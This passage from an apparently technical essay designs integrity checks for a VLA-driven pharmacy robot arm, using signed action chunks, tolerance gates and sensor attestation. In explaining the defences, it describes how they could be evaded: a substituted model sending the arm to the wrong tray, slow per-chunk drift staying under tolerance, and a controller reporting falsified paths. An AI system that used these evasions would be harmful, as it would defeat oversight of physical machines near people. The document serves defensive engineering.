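A steady drift produces only a small, constant residual, whose size depends on how fast the error grows. Summing the residual over the whole movement caught two of the five missed cases, but neither of the straight-line cases. Longari and colleagues argue that slow drift poses a limited threat of physical damage, though it could still cause product defects. In the pharmacy, 28 cm is almost half the distance between trays 3 and 7.

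One check took 1.408 ms on a real development board. Switching into and out of the TEE took 0.012 ms of that, much less than the 2 to 66 ms that Hasan and Mohan measured on other Arm systems. But the whole check would not fit into the 1 ms cycle of the vial arm's controller, so the arm would need a faster chip or a separate processor core for the check.

The researchers also compared the predicted and measured torques of a real six-motor arm in normal operation. The residuals were about a thousand times smaller than the alarm thresholds, which suggests few false alarms, but the researchers did not test attacks on that arm.

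Janus assumes that the sensors and the high-level controller are trustworthy. The controller computes the target for each joint, and Janus uses those targets as its reference, so an operator can give the robot a new task without reconfiguring the monitor. But if a substituted model sends the arm to tray 7, the movement matches the targets and Janus does not flag it.

### The signed chunk as a reference path

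TAT needs an intended path to compare with the motion. An engineer programs this path in advance for a conventional industrial robot, but a VLA model generates its path during the movement.

The signed action chunk could fill this gap, though no one appears to have tested it for attestation. In related work, *PATCH* (2026) uses a chunk to work out which part of the scene the arm is about to pass through, then monitors that area for changes that might affect the movement. It doesn't check a signature or prove to anyone else what the arm did.

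For the vial arm, each action is a change in position. The gate could start from the measured position x₀ and add up the actions:

x*_k = x₀ + a₁ + a₂ + … + a_k.

It would then require the measured position x_k to satisfy ‖x_k − x*_k‖ ≤ ε after every action. The gripper would need a separate rule for when it may open.

The gate has to allow for the controller's normal delay. If the arm follows its targets 20 ms late at 0.2 m/s, it is 4 mm behind. A tolerance of 5 mm would then leave only 1 mm for all other errors. It would be better for the gate to compare the arm's position with the target from 20 ms earlier. The tolerance might also have to be wider when a vial touches the tray, because contact can push the gripper off its path.

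The safety filter may legitimately change a chunk, for example by shortening an action to keep the arm away from a person. The arm should then follow the shortened action, so the reference for its motion has to be the filtered path. The gate should store the original signed chunk beside that path so that an auditor can repeat the filter's calculation.

If a robot replaces a chunk before finishing it, as π0 robots do, the gate would have to record the time of the switch. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which compares successive predictions to detect failures, suggests using shorter stretches when the later actions vary widely. The reference should likewise end where the robot stops executing the chunk.

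Slow drift would remain a problem. Suppose an altered controller pushes the arm 4 mm to the right during every chunk. Each new reference starts from the arm's measured position, so each chunk stays within the 5 mm tolerance. The deviations add up to 12 mm after three chunks, so a limit on their sum would expose the push, as in the comparison of two servers' chunks.

These records need little storage. At 1,400 bytes per chunk, an eight-hour shift produces about 40 MB of reference paths. Recording seven measured values 50 times per second adds another 40 MB. The measurements should come from joint sensors that sign their own readings or from an independent camera, because an altered controller could report the path it was supposed to follow instead of the one it took.

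Janus may be easier to adapt than TAT because it already accepts new targets during operation, but it assumes those targets are correct. A signed chunk would be evidence that the approved policy computed them, as long as a trusted component also did the filtering and interpolation.

Even so, the result would be weaker than trajectory integrity for a fixed program, because an engineer can inspect a programmed path before the robot runs it, but nobody inspects a chunk that arrives a moment before the arm moves. The arm can follow a mistaken chunk perfectly, so the gate would still need the pharmacist's mission token.

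The vial may also slip from the gripper even if the arm follows the correct path to the correct tray. *ETA* (2026), a proposal for AI agents that operate robots, notes that closing the gripper doesn't prove the robot has grasped anything. Its procedure checks whether the object moves with the gripper and whether its old position is empty, and requires a fresh observation after every action that changes the scene. The pharmacy could use a new camera image to confirm that vial A is in tray 3 before recording the placement as complete. That image needs the same protection as the policy's inputs, because an old image of a full tray could make a dropped vial appear to be in place.
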